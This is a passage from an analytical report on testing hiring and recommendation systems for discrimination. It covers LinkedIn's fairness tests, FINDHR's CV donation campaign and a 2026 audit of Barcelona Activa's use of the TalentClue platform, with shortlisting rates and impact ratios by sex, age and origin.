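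Osoba and colleagues report test results for two systems. The first ranked members, and the test compared Black, Hispanic and Native American members with everyone else. There was no significant sign that the system ranked either group unfairly in the top six places. The second system recommended jobs, and the quality of its recommendations did not differ significantly between six ethnic groups.

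These results are reassuring but limited. LinkedIn reports a disparity only if the groups' confidence intervals don't overlap, but intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the groups is statistically significant. The tests also left out residents of some US states because of local privacy laws. Every group in the job test scored below 80% of the average for the full test population, probably because of these exclusions, so the sample was not typical of the system's users.

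Airbnb and Meta have used outside partners. Airbnb's Project Lighthouse compares how often guests of different perceived races get their bookings accepted. One partner does the computation, and another organisation estimates race. Meta uses BISG and outside facilitators to measure how it delivers advertisements. None of the systems at LinkedIn, Airbnb or Meta tested an employer's hiring decisions, though LinkedIn's came closest.

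The insurer and its vendor could adopt LinkedIn's division of roles. The insurer would hold applicants' survey answers, the vendor would hold the scores, and they would match the two by encrypted application number. Using survey answers would also avoid BISG's estimation errors. But it is unclear whether Article 4a's ban on sharing sensitive data with other parties covers data that the recipient can't decrypt. LinkedIn avoids that question because its two teams work for the same company.

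Using a trusted third party would be simpler than LinkedIn's method. The third party could collect the ethnicity answers, receive coded results from the employer and return only group totals. But it would see each person's ethnicity and result together, so applicants would have to trust it with data that LinkedIn's method keeps separate.

### Donated applications

Some people will give their CVs to researchers. From June 2023 to the end of May 2024, FINDHR invited working or job-seeking residents of the European Economic Area and Switzerland to donate theirs. According to *Data Donation* (Saldivar, Wulf and Castillo, 2025), donors removed their name, contact details and photo, and uploaded a CV they would be comfortable posting online. People without a CV could type in their education and experience instead.

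Donors then answered optional questions about gender, sexual orientation, religion, ethnicity and disability. The survey asked whether others perceived them as foreign or not white, and separately whether they considered themselves part of an ethnic minority. Every sensitive question included the option "Prefer not to answer". A university ethics board approved the campaign after two rounds of review. Because the researchers collected no names, donors who wanted to withdraw had to give the time of their submission.

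Consent is a much sounder legal basis here than in recruitment, because a person who refuses to donate a CV doesn't risk losing a job. However, relying on consent makes the sample smaller and less typical. The campaign produced 1,139 usable donations containing 1,211 CVs. Among the donors, 229 belonged to a minority group, 192 were LGBTQ+ and 84 had a disability. Spanish speakers made 78% of the donations. Office and technology workers were more common than in the workforce, and manual workers were scarce.

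A vendor could run its tool on these CVs, but the result would be imprecise. If the tool advanced 15% of the 229 minority donors and 20% of the others, the ratio of selection rates would be 0.75, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.54 to 1.05. Donors also didn't apply for the same job, so there is no employer's decision to compare with the tool's.

FINDHR used the donations to create 1,730 synthetic CVs, which other researchers can use to compare ranking methods. The CVs contain education, work experience and skills, but no names or photos, so researchers can't use them on their own to test how a name affects a tool's results.

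BIAS, another EU-funded project, instead asked companies to donate anonymised CVs and cover letters by 31 January 2025 (*BIAS Data Donation Campaign*, 2024). This could bring in applications for real vacancies, but companies would decide whether to donate them, not the applicants. Fabris and colleagues recommend both optional surveys of applicants and broader donation campaigns, especially to cover disability and sexual orientation.

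### The Barcelona audit

FINDHR also led to an audit of real hiring records. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026), published in August 2026, examines Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency. Its analysts search for candidates with TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform, and send shortlists to employers. The audit covered about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy.

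The records covered candidates' sex, age, country of origin and education, and the vacancy's sector, salary band and contract type. They also showed whether each candidate had been matched, shortlisted, rejected or hired. Sex was missing from 24% of the entries and country of origin from 14.5%. The dataset contained nothing about candidates' skills or work experience, and its listed attributes didn't include ethnicity, religion, disability or sexual orientation.

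The audit divided the process into seven stages:

1. An employer submits a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to an analyst.
3. The analyst chooses search terms.
4. The analyst searches TalentClue.
5. TalentClue returns matching profiles.
6. The analyst selects a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews candidates and decides.

Galdón-Clavell could describe the risks at every stage but could measure only some of them. The agency kept no record of the analysts' search terms or the candidates the platform left out, and it didn't systematically collect employers' decisions. TalentClue let analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded when they did so.

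Overall, the process looked fair to women, who made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The shortlisting rates were less even:

| Groups compared | Shortlisting rates | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men, jobs under €15,000 | 9.53% and 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Women and men, €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% and 9.45% | 0.79 |
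| Women and men, over €24,000 | 6.74% and 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Women and men, part-time jobs | 12.12% and 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Women and men, full-time jobs | 9.00% and 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Women and men aged 46 to 55 | 10.4% and 13.3% | 0.77 |
| Non-binary candidates and men | 3.51% and 11.89% | 0.30 |
| Candidates from other EU countries and from Spain | 5.80% and 10.27% | 0.56 |
| Candidates from outside the EU and from Spain | 6.48% and 10.27% | 0.63 |

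Women's profiles also matched vacancies with lower pay. The average minimum salary was €16,492 for women and €17,639 for men, and it was lower for women in 15 of 20 sectors. In real estate and architecture, women made up 27.0% of the matched candidates but only 14.6% of the shortlists. In healthcare, their share rose by 4.9 percentage points.

Candidates with higher education had shortlisting rates 40% to 42% below those of high-school graduates. This affected women more, because they made up most of the better-educated groups. Employers may have wanted people for entry-level jobs, but the audit had no data on experience to test this explanation.

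People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's workforce but were effectively absent from the records. The agency may have failed to reach them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data.

The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022. Over the same period the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9%, so tougher competition may explain part of the change.

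The strongest findings, those for women, come from very large groups, but even these findings depend on the missing data. If 24% of the women's entries for medium-salary jobs had no recorded sex, and analysts shortlisted 8% of those entries instead of 7.43%, the impact ratio would rise from 0.79 to 0.80, assuming the men's rate stayed the same. The significance tests also treat each entry as independent, although one person can appear in many entries, so they may overstate how certain the results are.

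The figures for smaller groups are less reliable, and Galdón-Clavell calls them indicative. About 10 of the 285 entries for non-binary candidates led to a shortlist. The paper puts the size of the non-EU group at 242 but also reports that 0.077% of its candidates reached an employer. That would be less than one person, so the two figures can't refer to the same set of entries.

The audit required the agency's cooperation, five years of stored records and EU research funding. The funding conditions limited the audit to bias and fairness, so it didn't assess privacy. Most of its comparisons used sex and age, which Article 9 of the GDPR doesn't cover. Galdón-Clavell recommends continuous monitoring with support from outside evaluators. Audit companies could profit from this, including Eticas, where Galdón-Clavell works.

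TalentClue told neither the agency nor the auditors how its software matched and ranked candidates, or whether it had tested the software for bias. The audit showed that women were less likely to be shortlisted for full-time work, but without this information it couldn't determine how much the software, the analysts or differences between the candidates contributed.
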